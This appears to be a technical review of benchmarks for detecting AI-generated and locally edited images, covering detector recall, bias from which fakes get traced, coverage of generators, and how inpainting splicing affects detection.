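The 600 AI images come from 487 web pages on 162 sites, and the 638 photographs from 89 pages on 34 sites. The team chose photographs on themes that also occur among the fakes. Public affairs and conflict are the largest subject in both classes. Some AI images accompanied no false claim, including openly disclosed material such as a fashion campaign by the clothing company Mango, so the collection covers somewhat more than images offered as evidence.

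The team matched 20 edited images with their original photographs and recorded 24 links between a fake and a genuine photograph of the same event.

### Scores on WildAIGC-Bench

Yu and colleagues tested 24 detectors. The general-purpose multimodal models received only the image and a prompt asking for a verdict and a short reason. When a fake came inside a post or collage, the main scores use a version cropped to the image itself. The table gives the mean for each family.

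| Family | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy | Best in family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual detectors (10) | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.01% | B-Free, 66.60% |
| Forensic multimodal models (6) | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.44% | UniGenDet, 67.72% |
| General multimodal models (8) | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.14% | Gemini-3.8-Flash, 79.22% |

General models did better on both kinds of error, although nobody had trained them specifically for forensic work.

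The team also ran the visual and forensic detectors on eight earlier benchmarks that contain both classes. The eight are the four collections in the earlier table, three tests built mainly around generators, and RRDataset, which adds controlled re-sharing and recapture. Every visual detector scored lower on WildAIGC-Bench than its average on the eight, by 5 to 36 percentage points. The forensic models scored 10 to 23 points lower. The team did not run the general models on the earlier benchmarks, so this comparison excludes them.

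Performance fell mostly because the detectors missed more fakes. The visual detectors' recall was 21 to 70 points below its earlier average, while half of them wrongly flagged fewer photographs than before. Their ROC AUC also fell by 0.07 to 0.45, so a better threshold would not have recovered the loss.

The two best visual detectors, B-Free and the one trained with Dual Data Alignment, both used matched training data. Yu and colleagues trained two other detectors partly on social media images, including WildRF's. Those two had the highest averages on the earlier benchmarks, 92.3% and 95.0%, but scored 55.9% and 60.6% here. This further supports matching the training data, although the detectors differ in many other ways.

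The team's figures also allow a rough check of whether the older benchmarks rank the ten visual detectors correctly. The rank correlation with WildAIGC-Bench is 0.75 for ITW-SM, 0.71 for Chameleon, 0.64 for SynthWildX and 0.50 for WildRF. Among the generator-based tests, it is 0.54 for Synthbuster and 0.20 for the test set published with UniFD. It is 0.26 for Li and colleagues' AIGIBench. The benchmarks built from collected fakes tend to match WildAIGC-Bench more closely. But with ten detectors, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation beyond ±0.65 about one time in twenty, so the evidence is slight.

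Different detectors often missed the same images. For 222 of the 600 AI images (37%), at least three quarters of the 24 detectors accepted the image as real. For 96 images, at least three quarters of the detectors in each family did so. One of the hardest was an AI reconstruction of low-resolution footage that added facial details the recording does not show, and 23 detectors accepted it as real. Another, accepted by 22, was a genuine photograph of Australian ministers to which someone had added luxury clothing and logos.

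Combining families catches some of these missed fakes. Gemini caught 45 of the 94 that every visual detector missed. But flagging an image whenever either detector flags it also adds false alarms. Pairing a visual detector with a general model raised balanced accuracy above the general model's alone in only 35 of 80 combinations.

### How captions and watermarks affect recall

For 126 of the AI images, Yu and colleagues kept both the file as found, with its surrounding post or collage, and a cropped version. Cropping raised mean recall on these images by 5.0 points for the visual detectors and 4.6 for the forensic models, but lowered it by 12.8 for the general models. The team then sorted the images by what the crop had removed.

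| Removed by the crop | Images | Change in recall, general models | Change in recall, visual detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator mark or AI disclosure | 25 | −23.0 points | +3.6 points |
| Text about the claim or subject | 44 | −10.8 points | +5.2 points |
| Both | 12 | −44.8 points | +5.8 points |
| Neither | 35 | +1.1 points | +4.6 points |
| Unclear | 10 | −6.3 points | +8.0 points |

Cropping barely reduced general models' performance when it removed neither kind of clue, which suggests that they had been using the clues. Their explanations are consistent with this. GPT-5.6-sol rejected a post about a train because of a visible watermark from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but accepted the same picture without it. It also doubted a cricket post whose caption placed two players at a final, but accepted the pictures without the caption. The effect sizes are uncertain because the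 groups are small and cropping also enlarges the picture within the frame.

The surroundings mostly distract visual detectors. Cropping removes them but also enlarges the target, so the team tested the effects separately by blurring everything outside the target and leaving its size unchanged. One of their own detectors caught 13 of the 126 fakes in the original files, 16 with blurred surroundings and 18 after cropping. Removing the distraction and enlarging the target may both have helped, but the differences are only a few images.

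Whether the full post or the crop is the better test depends on the use. A fact-checker usually has the whole post and can reasonably use its caption, but a forger can crop out a watermark. A false caption may also lead a model to call a genuine photograph fake, and people do circulate genuine photographs with false captions. WildAIGC-Bench's false-positive rates do not cover this risk because all 638 photographs in the benchmark are bare files without a surrounding post. For the same reason, the presence of a post in the uncropped files could reveal that an image belongs to the fake class, so the cropped scores are the fairer comparison.

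### The fakes that nobody traces

WildAIGC-Bench includes only fakes that somebody has traced. If t is their share of all circulating fakes, then:

- Recall on all fakes = t × recall on traced fakes + (1 − t) × recall on untraced fakes

The benchmark estimates recall only on fakes that investigators have traced, and Gemini's is 60%. If investigators trace half of all fakes, Gemini's overall recall would be 45% if it catches 30% of the untraced ones, and 70% if it catches 80% of them. Nobody knows what share of fakes investigators trace or what the recall is on the rest.

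Even the direction of the error is unclear. Traced fakes may be easier to detect than average if investigations begin with a visible flaw or a watermark, but they may be harder because fact-checkers also concentrate on images that have already convinced many people. Collections based on disclosure have a similar selection problem, because they include only fakes whose makers or sharers admit to using AI.

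A few sites also supplied much of the sample. The fact-checking site Lead Stories supplied 131 of the 600 AI images, and the five largest sources supplied 46%. The photographs are more concentrated, with two broadcasters' sites, Australia's abc.net.au and the American abcnews.com, supplying 59% and the top five supplying 89%.

To check whether pages with many images affected the results, Yu and colleagues gave each page the same weight. This lowered balanced accuracy for 23 of the 24 detectors, by up to 5.8 points. Gemini remained first but fell from 79.2% to 76.6%. The images on pages with many images were therefore somewhat easier to classify overall. The check does not correct for a dominant site, because a site with many pages still has a large share of the total weight.

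### Photographs and fakes from different sites

Most of the real photographs in WildAIGC-Bench come from news galleries, while many of the fakes come from fact-checks and social media posts, so the two groups may differ in size, compression and photographic style. Deepfake-Eval-2024 reduces this risk by drawing real and fake images from the same submissions. Testing a simple rule based on file dimensions or compression on WildAIGC-Bench, as Pandey did on Chameleon, would show how well those properties alone separate real images from fakes.

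Visual detectors apparently gained little from any such shortcut, since most scored only slightly above chance. The differences may even have hurt them, because a detector that treats compression as a sign of authenticity, like the one Grommelt and colleagues tested, could mistake a heavily recompressed fake for a real image. Yu and colleagues attribute the low scores to realistic content, local edits and damage from sharing. That is plausible, but their comparison with earlier benchmarks does not separate these causes from each other or from the choice of sources.

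The general models' low false-positive rates warrant more caution. Gemini wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs, but the set consists largely of professional news pictures. Its error rate could be much higher on dim or blurry phone snapshots that have been reposted.

Pairing a fake with a photograph of the same event partly controls for subject matter. A detector passes if it flags the fake and accepts the photograph. The best three models, including Gemini, passed on 12 of the 24 pairs. Gemini's overall error rates correspond to about 14 expected passes, so the result is consistent with its main score, but 24 pairs are too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

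### Models that may have seen the answers

General multimodal models are trained on large amounts of web material, which may include the fakes in the benchmark and the articles that exposed them. A model could identify a fake by matching it to a picture in its training data, reproducing the published verdict on the story, or using information about the event that shows the scene never happened. Yu and colleagues name prior exposure as a possible influence on the results but did not measure it.

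One of their examples shows why the possibilities are hard to separate. The general model Kimi-K3 correctly flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign burning, citing the sign's survival of the January 2025 wildfires and irregularities in the letters and flames. GPT-5.6-sol accepted the same picture as real. Kimi may have reasoned from what it had learned about the wildfires, or it may have learned from a fact-check that this picture was fake. Its explanation doesn't settle which, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict. Three models also rejected a picture of a giant octopus on a beach, citing its scale and anatomy. Those reasons require no knowledge of a particular event, although these models too could have seen the picture before.

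This affects how to interpret the 15-point lead in balanced accuracy that the general models have over the visual detectors. Knowledge of past events helps when someone recirculates an old fake, but much less with a picture of something that happened an hour ago, before anyone has written about it. If much of the lead depends on such knowledge, the scores overestimate how well the general models would do on breaking news.

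### What a repeat on fresh images would settle

Yu and colleagues' searches continue to run, so the team could repeat the test on new cases. The models would have to stay unchanged and have no web access, and every fake would have to have first appeared after the model's training data ended. Recall might also change because newer fakes are harder or easier. The visual detectors can serve as a rough control for that, since they cannot look up an event in memory:

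- Estimated effect of prior knowledge = (fall in general models' recall) − (fall in visual detectors' recall)

If the general models' mean recall fell from 52% to 37% and the visual detectors' fell from 28% to 23%, the estimate would be 15 − 5 = 10 points. This assumes that changes in the fakes affect both families equally, which may not be true. About 300 new fakes would be enough to detect a 10-point fall in a single model's recall if it were near 60%, because the margin of error on the change would be about 7 points.

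If the general models kept their lead in the repeated test, earlier exposure could not be the main explanation. If they lost it, their earlier lead might have come from training on the pictures themselves or only on information about the events. Newly made fakes of old, well-documented events could separate these explanations, because the training data could cover the events but could not include the pictures.

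Collecting fresh images in the same way would preserve the bias towards traceable fakes. A better source would be every image that a checking service receives during a fixed period, including those it cannot classify. Suppose the service confirms 300 fakes and 500 photographs but cannot decide on another 200 images. A detector that flags 180 of the confirmed fakes has a recall of 60% on them. If all the undecided images were also fakes, its overall recall would be between 36%, if it flagged none of them, and 76%, if it flagged them all. Reporting that range would show how much the estimate depends on images that nobody could trace.

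## Covering many generators and keeping the test current

A benchmark of circulated fakes can include a new generator only after someone has used it to make a fake and an investigator has traced that fake. Some of the fakes come from generators that nobody has identified, so the benchmark can't fully show which generators a detector misses. Builders who prioritize breadth choose the generators themselves, so they usually know which one made each fake.

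### Detectors often fail on unfamiliar generators

A detector learns the traces that generators leave in its training images, and another generator may leave different ones. In *OPENFAKE*, Livernoche, Arodi and colleagues (2025) trained a network on GenImage and tested it on newer generators. It flagged nearly all images from FLUX.1 Schnell, an open model, but only 31.5% of those from the same company's commercial FLUX1.1 Pro and 9.0% of those from Midjourney 6. A benchmark with FLUX.1 Schnell as its only generator would have made the network look excellent.

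The team then trained the same network on its own dataset, OpenFake, which covers 18 generation methods. In a test on 163 fakes and 1,057 real images from social media around the 2025 Canadian election, this version detected 86.5% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 2.4% of the real images. The version trained on GenImage detected 4.3% of the fakes.

Existing detectors also perform worse as generators change. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested several of them on images from X's Community Notes and found that performance fell by roughly 16% to 36% between early 2023 and late 2025. False-positive rates stayed about the same, so the decline came mainly from detectors missing more fakes.

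The most recent evidence comes from *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 released detectors on 26 generators from 2025 and 2026. Most scored close to 50%, and three flagged at most 0.2% of the fakes. The team then retrained the detectors on 12,660 images, 5% of the dataset, and tested them on the rest. Wang and colleagues' 2019 detector rose from 52.8% to 84.8%, so an old design could recognise the new images after training on examples. The best detector, the team's own, reached 88.5%. The training and test images came from the same 26 generators, so the retrained detectors' scores apply only to familiar generators.

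But newer generators are not always harder to detect. The network trained on GenImage flagged 95.2% of the images from Midjourney 7, ten times its rate on Midjourney 6. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports a mean ROC AUC of 0.961 for its detector, FOX, across 33 generators, and 0.934 on the 14 released after December 2024. SPAI, retrained on the same data as FOX, scored 0.822 on all 33 and 0.825 on the newer 14. A detector's age therefore doesn't reliably predict which generators it will miss, so builders have to test each generator.

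### Four ways to broaden a test

The table compares four attempts to cover more generators. For OpenFake it counts the generators with separate results.

| Benchmark | Generators in the test | Fakes per generator in the test | How it stays current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Forensics | 21 | about 1,200 on average | No schedule |
| AI-GenBench | 36 | 1,000 | Later versions add new periods |
| OpenFake | 23 | 200 to 1,000 | Users submit fakes that fool a detector |
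| Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS | 43 | 250 | Periodic updates |

The first relies on using a large number of models. In *Community Forensics*, Park and Owens (2024) collected 2.7 million images from 4,803 models. They automatically downloaded 4,763 of the models from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, starting with the most popular, and made about 400 images with each. All 4,763 appear to be latent diffusion models, and a large share adapt Stable Diffusion. Images from almost all the models are used for training. The test set covers 11 commercial models and ten open ones that the training set leaves out.

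Park and Owens trained detectors on 100,000 images while varying the number of downloaded models that generated them from 3 to 3,333. Performance improved with the number of models, even on GANs, but levelled off beyond about 1,000. Differences in design also mattered. On commercial generators, a detector trained on 19 hand-picked models of several types did about as well as one trained on all 4,763 downloaded models, with fewer than half as many images. The dataset therefore contains less variety than the count of 4,803 suggests.

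Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025), in *AI-GenBench*, test whether detectors can keep up with new releases. They order 36 generators by release date, from March 2017 to August 2024, and divide them into nine groups of four. Researchers train a detector on the first group and test it on the second, then train it on the first two and test it on the third, and so on:

- Next-period score = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S₈) / 8

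Here S₁ is the score on the second group after training on the first, and S₈ is the score on the ninth after training on the first eight. The best next-period accuracy was 85.3%, and the best mean AUC was 0.942. The largest drop came in the eighth group, which introduced Stable Diffusion, and a smaller one came in the sixth, which contained some of its forerunners.

This design imitates how someone might retrain a detector regularly and rely on it between updates. But every entrant must use the same training data, so the benchmark compares training methods and cannot assess a finished commercial detector. The benchmark's newest generators are two versions of FLUX.1 from August 2024.

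OpenFake has users look for a detector's weaknesses. Its platform, OpenFake Arena, works like a game:

1. The site shows a text prompt that a model wrote from a real photograph.
2. The user makes an image for it with any generator or editing tool.
3. CLIP, a model that measures how well an image fits a text, checks that the image matches the prompt.
4. A detector judges the image. If it accepts the image as real, the user earns a point and the image joins the benchmark.
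5. The team periodically retrains the detector on the new images.

The Arena can pick up images from a new generator within days of its release, even if the team does not know the generator exists. But the resulting sample is heavily skewed. If the detector catches 95% of submissions, only the other 5% enter the benchmark, and that detector's recall on them is zero by design. Another detector's recall on those images would not show how well it handles submissions in general. The REALIS team avoided selecting images by detectors' mistakes for a similar reason.

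The labels are also open to cheating. A user could submit the photograph the prompt came from. It would fit the prompt, and the detector would rightly accept it as real. Livernoche and colleagues describe a periodic review of submissions as a safeguard.

The fourth benchmark comes from Microsoft, Northwestern University and the human rights organisation WITNESS. In *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics*, Roca, Postiglione and colleagues (2025) argue that a test needs a few images from many generators rather than millions from a few. By collecting only 250 images from each generator, the team can include services that work only through a web page, where someone has to make every image by hand. The team also kept the benchmark small to discourage developers from training on it. Because it can't prevent such training, it advises organisations not to use the benchmark to choose a commercial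 detector.

With 250 images from one generator, a recall of 60% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a serious weakness. The false-positive rate is harder to measure because the team describes no set of photographs to accompany the generated images. The benchmark does include real cases that experts analysed for journalists and human rights groups, and the experts judged some of these likely to be authentic.

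### What DailyBench shows about current generators

DailyBench, from July 2026, covers fewer but newer generators. For its fully synthetic part, FakeBench, Jiang and colleagues took photographs from LAION-Aesthetics V2, a web collection in which a model has scored each picture for visual appeal. They kept photographs that scored at least 6 and measured at least 512 pixels on the shorter side, and applied the same limits to the fakes.

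The filter removes failed generations, but it selects images for attractiveness rather than believability. A dull phone picture of a blocked fire exit could be excellent false evidence and still score below 6.

The table shows the seven generators, with the recall of two of the strongest detectors. PROBE is the detector of Cao and colleagues.

| Generator | Access | Pairs of photograph and fake | Recall, DINO-Det | Recall, PROBE |
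|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Open | 19,398 | 73.9% | 96.7% |
| FLUX.1 | Open | 20,328 | 86.8% | 19.2% |
| FLUX.2 | Open | 12,456 | 51.5% | 28.7% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | Open | 20,272 | 58.9% | 77.4% |
| Z-Image | Open | 19,321 | 57.3% | 71.6% |
| Nano Banana 2 | Commercial | 245 | 29.4% | 42.5% |
| GPT-Image 2 | Commercial | 274 | 54.4% | 36.1% |

FLUX.1 is the easiest generator for DINO-Det and the hardest for PROBE. A benchmark with only FLUX models would favour DINO-Det, while one with only Stable Diffusion 3.5 would favour PROBE.

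Nine of the 17 detectors in Jiang and colleagues' results scored at least 91% balanced accuracy on GenImage, but the same nine scored between 49.8% and 79.8% on FakeBench. Jiang and colleagues report the fall as 91–96% to 52–79%, but those ranges cover slightly different sets of detectors, because the 52% belongs to B-Free, which scored 89.3% on GenImage.

The FakeBench average gives every generator equal weight, so the 274 pairs from GPT-Image 2 count as much as the 20,328 from FLUX.1. A small set of images can therefore shift a detector's average. LTD, for example, flagged 69% of the GPT-Image 2 images but no more than about 5% from any other generator, and its average of 56.0% would drop to 51.3% without GPT-Image 2.

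### How precisely a few generators estimate the average

If the generators in a benchmark were a random sample from a larger population, the uncertainty in their average score would be:

- Standard error = √( s² / G + w² / (G × n) )

In this formula, G is the number of generators, n is the number of pairs from each, s is the spread of true scores between generators, and w is the random variation from one pair to the next.

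Suppose that a detector's balanced accuracy varies between generators with a standard deviation of 15 points. This is realistic for some detectors, since PROBE's FakeBench scores have a standard deviation of 14.3. Even with very many images, testing on seven generators gives a standard error of the mean of 15/√7, or 5.7 points, and a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. Testing on 42 generators, the number in REALIS, reduces the standard error to 15/√42, or 2.3 points, and the margin of error to about 5 points.

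Adding more images per generator barely reduces the standard error. For a detector with 60% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, w is about 29 points. Using 20,000 pairs from each of seven generators instead of 250 would reduce the standard error from 5.71 to 5.67 points. This supports Roca and colleagues' preference for small samples from many generators, at least for estimating an average.

Comparing two detectors is easier, because both are tested on the same generators. Jiang and colleagues' own detector, FPD, leads DINO-Det by 3.3 points on FakeBench. Each detector's average has a standard error of about 3.5 points, but the standard error of the difference is only 1.4 points, because the two detectors tend to do poorly on the same generators.

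### Generators are not a random sample

Builders choose generators that are well known, affordable and able to make good pictures. They don't draw them at random, and no complete list exists to draw from. Jiang and colleagues also left out Infinity because its images were too easy to detect. Adding more generators doesn't correct this kind of selection. If someone only wants to know about the seven generators in FakeBench, however, no generators are being sampled, so only the number of images matters.

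Generators are also related to each other. The list that Roca and colleagues publish includes seven versions or derivatives of Stable Diffusion and five of FLUX. A detector that recognises one version will often recognise the next, so each relative adds less information than an unrelated generator would. If the generators come in families of m members, and scores within a family have a correlation of ρ, then:

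- Effective number of generators = G / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 42 generators in seven families of six and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of generators is 12. The standard error in the example above would be 4.3 points instead of 2.3.

Jiang and colleagues retrained detectors on images from a single generator, Qwen-Image, and tested them on all seven generators. LTD's score rose from 56.0% to 92.8% and B-Free's from 52.7% to 91.8%. These gains could be evidence that even generators from different companies resemble each other.

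A difference in image size between the photographs and the fakes may explain part of this gain. After retraining, B-Free made no errors on the images from Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image 2 or on the photographs paired with them, although it had not trained on images from either service. Jiang and colleagues give 512 by 512 pixels as the average size of the photographs and 512 as the minimum, so almost all of them must be exactly that size. The fakes average 777 by 774. If the training images had the same difference, detectors could have learned to recognise traces of resizing in the photographs.

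Results on images collected from the web fit this explanation. Retraining lowered B-Free's average on these images from 88.6% to 54.5% and DINO-Det's from 93.8% to 71.6%. But the web collections also include images from older generators, so the retrained detectors may instead have become too specialised in new ones.

Ding and colleagues' results also suggest that a benchmark can cover many current generators and still produce a misleading score because of its photographs. When they tested their retrained detectors on DailyBench, the best score was 69.8%. On 37 generators from Treasure, the benchmark in *Fleet* (2026), it was 68.3%. LTD still flagged 94.0% of the fakes in DailyBench but accepted only 9.9% of the photographs as real, compared with 76.4% in AIGI-26. Both benchmarks take their photographs from LAION-Aesthetics V2, so the difference probably lies in how the builders selected or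 processed them.

Amanzadi, Dehghanian and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection in *Redefining Generalization in Visual Domains*, that a detector has to handle unfamiliar subjects as well as unfamiliar generators. They built a 12-generator benchmark, OmniGen, with a wide range of subjects. Their evidence is that detectors do much worse on some collections than on others. For example, the released version of one detector, LASTED, scored 93.6% on GenImage and 61.4% on Chameleon. But those collections also differ in their generators, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the drop comes from the subjects.

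### The cost of commercial generators

Builders can run an open model on their own computers as often as they like, but for a commercial model they have to pay for each image or make it by hand on a website. Jiang and colleagues blame limited access and cost for their small commercial samples. Ding and colleagues saved money by reusing images that another team had made with five generators to test how well models follow complicated prompts. These images probably differ in subject from the ones made for AIGI-26, so a detector's low score on those five generators could be due to the prompts rather than the generators.

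Some commercial providers also forbid customers to use the output to build competing products. Livernoche and colleagues therefore released the OpenFake images from those providers under a non-commercial licence, which prevents companies that sell detectors from training on them.

A benchmark that left out commercial generators would have a serious gap. In OpenFake's survey, people did no better than chance on images from Google's Imagen 3. Small samples of commercial generators' images are a reasonable compromise. DINO-Det's recall of 29.4% on 245 Nano Banana 2 images has a margin of error of about 6 points, which is precise enough to show that the detector misses most of that generator's images.

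### Keeping scores comparable after an update

Updating a benchmark lets it cover new generators and test detectors on images that developers can't already have used for training. But if the test changes, a higher score may reflect a better detector or an easier test. Pellegrini and colleagues plan a separate leaderboard for each version of AI-GenBench, which prevents false comparisons but also makes it impossible to track progress across versions.

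A benchmark can change often. The DailyBench paper appeared in July 2026, and Ding and colleagues cite its sixth version, from 22 October. The images may not have changed each time, but the paper gives LOTA's FakeBench score as 57.0% in the text and 49.8% in the tables, and one of these figures may be left over from an earlier version. Anyone who quotes a score should also give the version.

Old versions can be hard to preserve. Park and Owens warn that others may not be able to rebuild the full test set exactly, because some of the photographs are provided only as web links that could stop working. They also offer a version with openly licensed photographs that anyone can store and share.

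Builders can compare scores across two versions of a benchmark by running the same unchanged detectors on both. Suppose detector A scored 80% on the first version and a newer detector, B, scores 76% on the second. If A scores only 70% on the second version, B is better on current generators despite scoring below A's original 80%. Builders would need several reference detectors, because new generators don't affect all detectors equally. They would also have to keep working copies, which is difficult for commercial detectors that change without notice.

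### What usage data would settle

A detector's recall in practice depends on how many fakes people make with each generator. An average that weights generators equally estimates this recall only if people make the same number of fakes with each generator, or if the detector does equally well on all of them.

DINO-Det's mean recall on the seven FakeBench generators is 58.9%. If Nano Banana 2 made half of all fakes, GPT-Image 2 made 30% and the other five made 4% each, DINO-Det's recall in use would be 44.1%. These shares are invented, and nobody has published real figures for the fakes that reach newsrooms or courts. Download counts, which Park and Owens used to choose models, exclude commercial services and don't show how many images people make. Even the number of images each service produces would be a poor guide, since people may use one service mostly for advertising and another mostly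 for deception.

Checking services could collect better data by recording the generator of each confirmed fake whenever a watermark or the maker's statement identifies it. Each generator's share of these fakes would help show how many generators a benchmark needs to cover. If ten generators made 90% of the fakes, builders could measure recall on those ten carefully, and overall recall could vary by only 10 percentage points depending on the rest. If the top ten made 40%, it could vary by 60 points, and a broad sample of minor generators would be worth including.

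Builders could also check whether weighting generators by usage changes the ranking of detectors. If it rarely does, a simple average would be good enough for choosing a detector, but not for predicting how many fakes it will miss. Records of which generator made each fake would over-represent generators that add watermarks, because watermarked images are easier to trace. The services would therefore also need to report how many confirmed fakes they could not trace to any generator.

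## Whether and how to include locally tampered images

A benchmark builder needs to know how people use generators as well as which ones they use. The same model can create a street that never existed or remove two parked vehicles from a photograph of a real one. Some builders test only fully generated images. Others add locally edited images and label both kinds fake, and a few put tampered photographs in a separate class and also test whether a detector can locate the edit.

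### Three ways to label an edit

GenImage and REALIS leave out local edits. This keeps the labels simple, because a generator produced every pixel of every fake. It also lets builders give all generators the same prompt, and it suits the many detectors trained on whole generated images. *TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) tested such detectors on edited photographs but skipped every edit that left the surrounding pixels untouched, because the detectors "consistently fail" on those edits. But a benchmark without local edits cannot show how a detector would handle the fire-hazard photograph.

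*UniAIDet* (Zhang and Wan, 2025) puts fully generated and partly edited images in a single fake class. It defines an image as synthetic if an AI model produced at least one of its pixels, and real otherwise. Its 80,000 images include photographs and artworks, and its 20 models include text-to-image generators, inpainting models, face-swapping tools and editors that follow written instructions. Zhang and Wan argue that the problem with generated images is the generative process, not a lack of realism, so the size of the edit shouldn't matter. This rule suits a platform that wants to label every image generated or edited with AI. However, a single recall figure can hide poor performance on edits. The visual detector SAFE flagged 59.8% of the synthetic photographs, but it did well on most of the whole-image generators and badly on most of the editing models.

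SID-Set, which Huang and colleagues published in 2025 for detecting fakes on social media, separates tampered photographs from fully synthetic images and supplies a mask (a map of the altered region) for each edit. Zhang and Wan object that it uses only two generative models. A separate class for tampered photographs makes sense if the two verdicts lead to different actions. A newsroom can discard a fully synthetic image, but most of a tampered photograph may still be good evidence, and a reviewer needs to know which part to distrust. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *From Masks to Pixels and Meaning*, consider the extra class unnecessary, because a fully synthetic image is the case in which every pixel is tampered. That argument assumes that changed pixels coincide with changed content, which is often untrue in AI editing.

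### What inpainting does to the rest of the photograph

Someone who inpaints a photograph marks a region and describes what should appear there. A latent diffusion model then works in three steps:

1. An encoder compresses the whole photograph.
2. The model generates new content for the marked region of the compressed version and tries to preserve the rest.
3. A decoder turns the whole compressed version back into pixels.

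The third step recomputes every pixel, including those far from the edit. The background looks the same but loses some of its finest detail and camera noise, and it gains the decoder trace that Pandey's test looks for. The software can return this fully regenerated picture, or it can paste only the marked region back into the original photograph:

- Spliced image = M × regenerated image + (1 − M) × original photograph

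Here M is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside it. Photoshop's Generative Fill restores the background this way, as do optional settings in two widely used open tools.

Mareen and colleagues made both versions of many edits for their dataset, TGIF2, which contains 271,788 edited images based on 3,124 photographs. They tested localizers, programs that mark the altered pixels, and scored them by F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of marked pixels that are altered) and recall (the share of altered pixels that are marked). The table's averages cover slightly different sets of editing models, because some models produced only one version.

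| Localizer | F1, spliced edits | F1, fully regenerated edits |
|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| TruFor | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| MMFusion | 0.64 | 0.13 |

These localizers look for a region whose noise or compression differs from its surroundings. Full regeneration processes both the same way, so the difference disappears.

Whole-image detectors, by contrast, did well on the fully regenerated edits. B-Free had an average ROC AUC of 0.90, and PatchCraft, another visual detector, had 0.95. B-Free's AUC was close to 1.00 on edits by two Stable Diffusion models but between 0.77 and 0.88 on edits by the newer FLUX.1 models, so newer models may be leaving a weaker trace across the whole image.

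A benchmark that includes only edits pasted back into the original photograph, or only the complete pictures that editors return, favors one kind of detector. Zhang and Wan pasted back every edit, even when the editor had returned a complete new picture. The low scores they report for whole-image detectors apply to spliced edits and may not apply to those editors' default output.

### What detectors respond to when only the edit is synthetic

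A detector that flags a fully regenerated edit may be responding to the new content or only to the re-encoded background. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, separated these explanations by restoring the original pixels outside the mask and leaving the synthetic content unchanged. They call this procedure Inpainting Exchange.

Each of the 30,000 matched triplets contains a photograph, its regenerated edit and its spliced edit. The photographs come from four collections of faces, streets, indoor rooms and general scenes. The median mask covers about 4% of the picture. All three versions went through the same JPEG saving procedure, so detectors could not tell them apart by file format.

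| Detector | Recall, fully regenerated edits | Recall, spliced edits |
|---|---|---|
| Dual Data Alignment | 97.9% | 19.5% |
| B-Free | 97.5% | 64.9% |
| Corvi2023 | 89.0% | 11.4% |
| Sightengine (commercial) | 86.2% | 12.0% |
| Hive (commercial) | 83.4% | 10.2% |
| UniFD | 15.9% | 15.4% |

UniFD's detection rate barely fell because it had detected few of the edits before. Most of the other detectors had seemed to find nearly every edit, but they missed at least 80% of them once the original background was restored.

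The team then tested Corvi2023, a detector that relies on frequency patterns, by varying the background and the content separately. The table shows how often it classified each kind of image as fake.

| | Original pixels outside the edit | Every pixel re-encoded |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing edited | 1% | 91% |
| One region replaced | 11% | 89% |

Replacing a region but keeping the original background raised the flagging rate by 10 points, while re-encoding the photograph without editing it raised the rate by 90 points. When the researchers put the real object back into a regenerated picture, Corvi2023 still flagged 88% of the images.

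The visible join around a pasted region doesn't explain the result, since softening it left detection just as low. Edits by RePaint, a model that works directly on pixels and never re-encodes the background, had a detection rate of 10%.

B-Free probably detects small local edits far better than chance, although Nebioglu and colleagues describe its performance on them as falling towards chance. They report that its score drops to 56% on images whose masks cover at most a fifth of the picture, which make up about 76% of the set. This score appears to be recall, since 56% on small masks and 93% on larger ones would average to the reported recall of 64.9%. It cannot be accuracy, because even a perfect score on the larger masks would then give 67% overall, and the reported accuracy is 81.1%. If it is recall, B-Free caught more than half of the small edits while flagging about 3% of the photographs.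 It probably held up because Guillaro and colleagues had trained it partly on local edits with the original background pasted back.

Training on spliced edits helped less in the team's own experiments. One standard network trained on an equal mix of regenerated and spliced edits reached 88.8% accuracy on regenerated edits and 69.4% on spliced ones. Its accuracy fell to 58.6% on spliced edits from an inpainting model absent from its training data.

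People also found the spliced edits harder. In a test with 153 participants, they recognised 63.8% of the regenerated edits and 56.2% of the spliced ones. They wrongly labelled 28.4% of the unedited photographs as edited, so they still did better than guessing on the spliced edits.

### Authentic images with the same processing

The unedited but re-encoded photograph in the second table is a control that goes through the same processing as the edit, with no change of content. Without it, a detector could get full marks by flagging every photograph that has passed through an autoencoder, even though it would also flag genuine pictures that somebody had run through a harmless app.

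Uluirmak and Kurban (2026), in *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement*, build their whole benchmark, BG-REAL, around such controls. It has 25,624 images based on 2,485 photographs with a clear main subject. The edits keep the subject and change the background, for instance by pasting the subject into another photograph, generating a new scene behind it or removing an object. Each kind of edit has its own control:

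- For a subject pasted into another photograph, the control is the same subject pasted onto a resampled copy of its own photograph.
- For a generated background, the control is the photograph passed through the same model's autoencoder, with the subject's original pixels restored.
- For a composite whose colours an AI tool has matched, the control is the photograph passed through that tool.

All versions of one photograph share a file format and JPEG quality. Uluirmak and Kurban compute the ROC AUC between each kind of edit and its controls. A detector that responds only to processing scores about 0.5, no matter how well it separates edits from untouched photographs.

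None of the seven detectors they tested as released had an ordinary AUC above 0.745, and B-Free flagged most of the authentic images that had passed through a diffusion autoencoder. Retraining on the benchmark raised the best detectors' AUC to about 0.95, although local edits remained hard to detect. The controls indicate that these detectors had learned to recognise whole-background replacements themselves and not just the processing, at least for the generators in their training data.

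Adding controls takes only two more operations per photograph. A builder who inpaints a photograph already has the original and the regenerated edit, and still needs to make the spliced edit and pass the original through the autoencoder. These four images fill the four cells of the table above, so the builder can separate any detector's response to content from its response to processing.

### Scores on current editors

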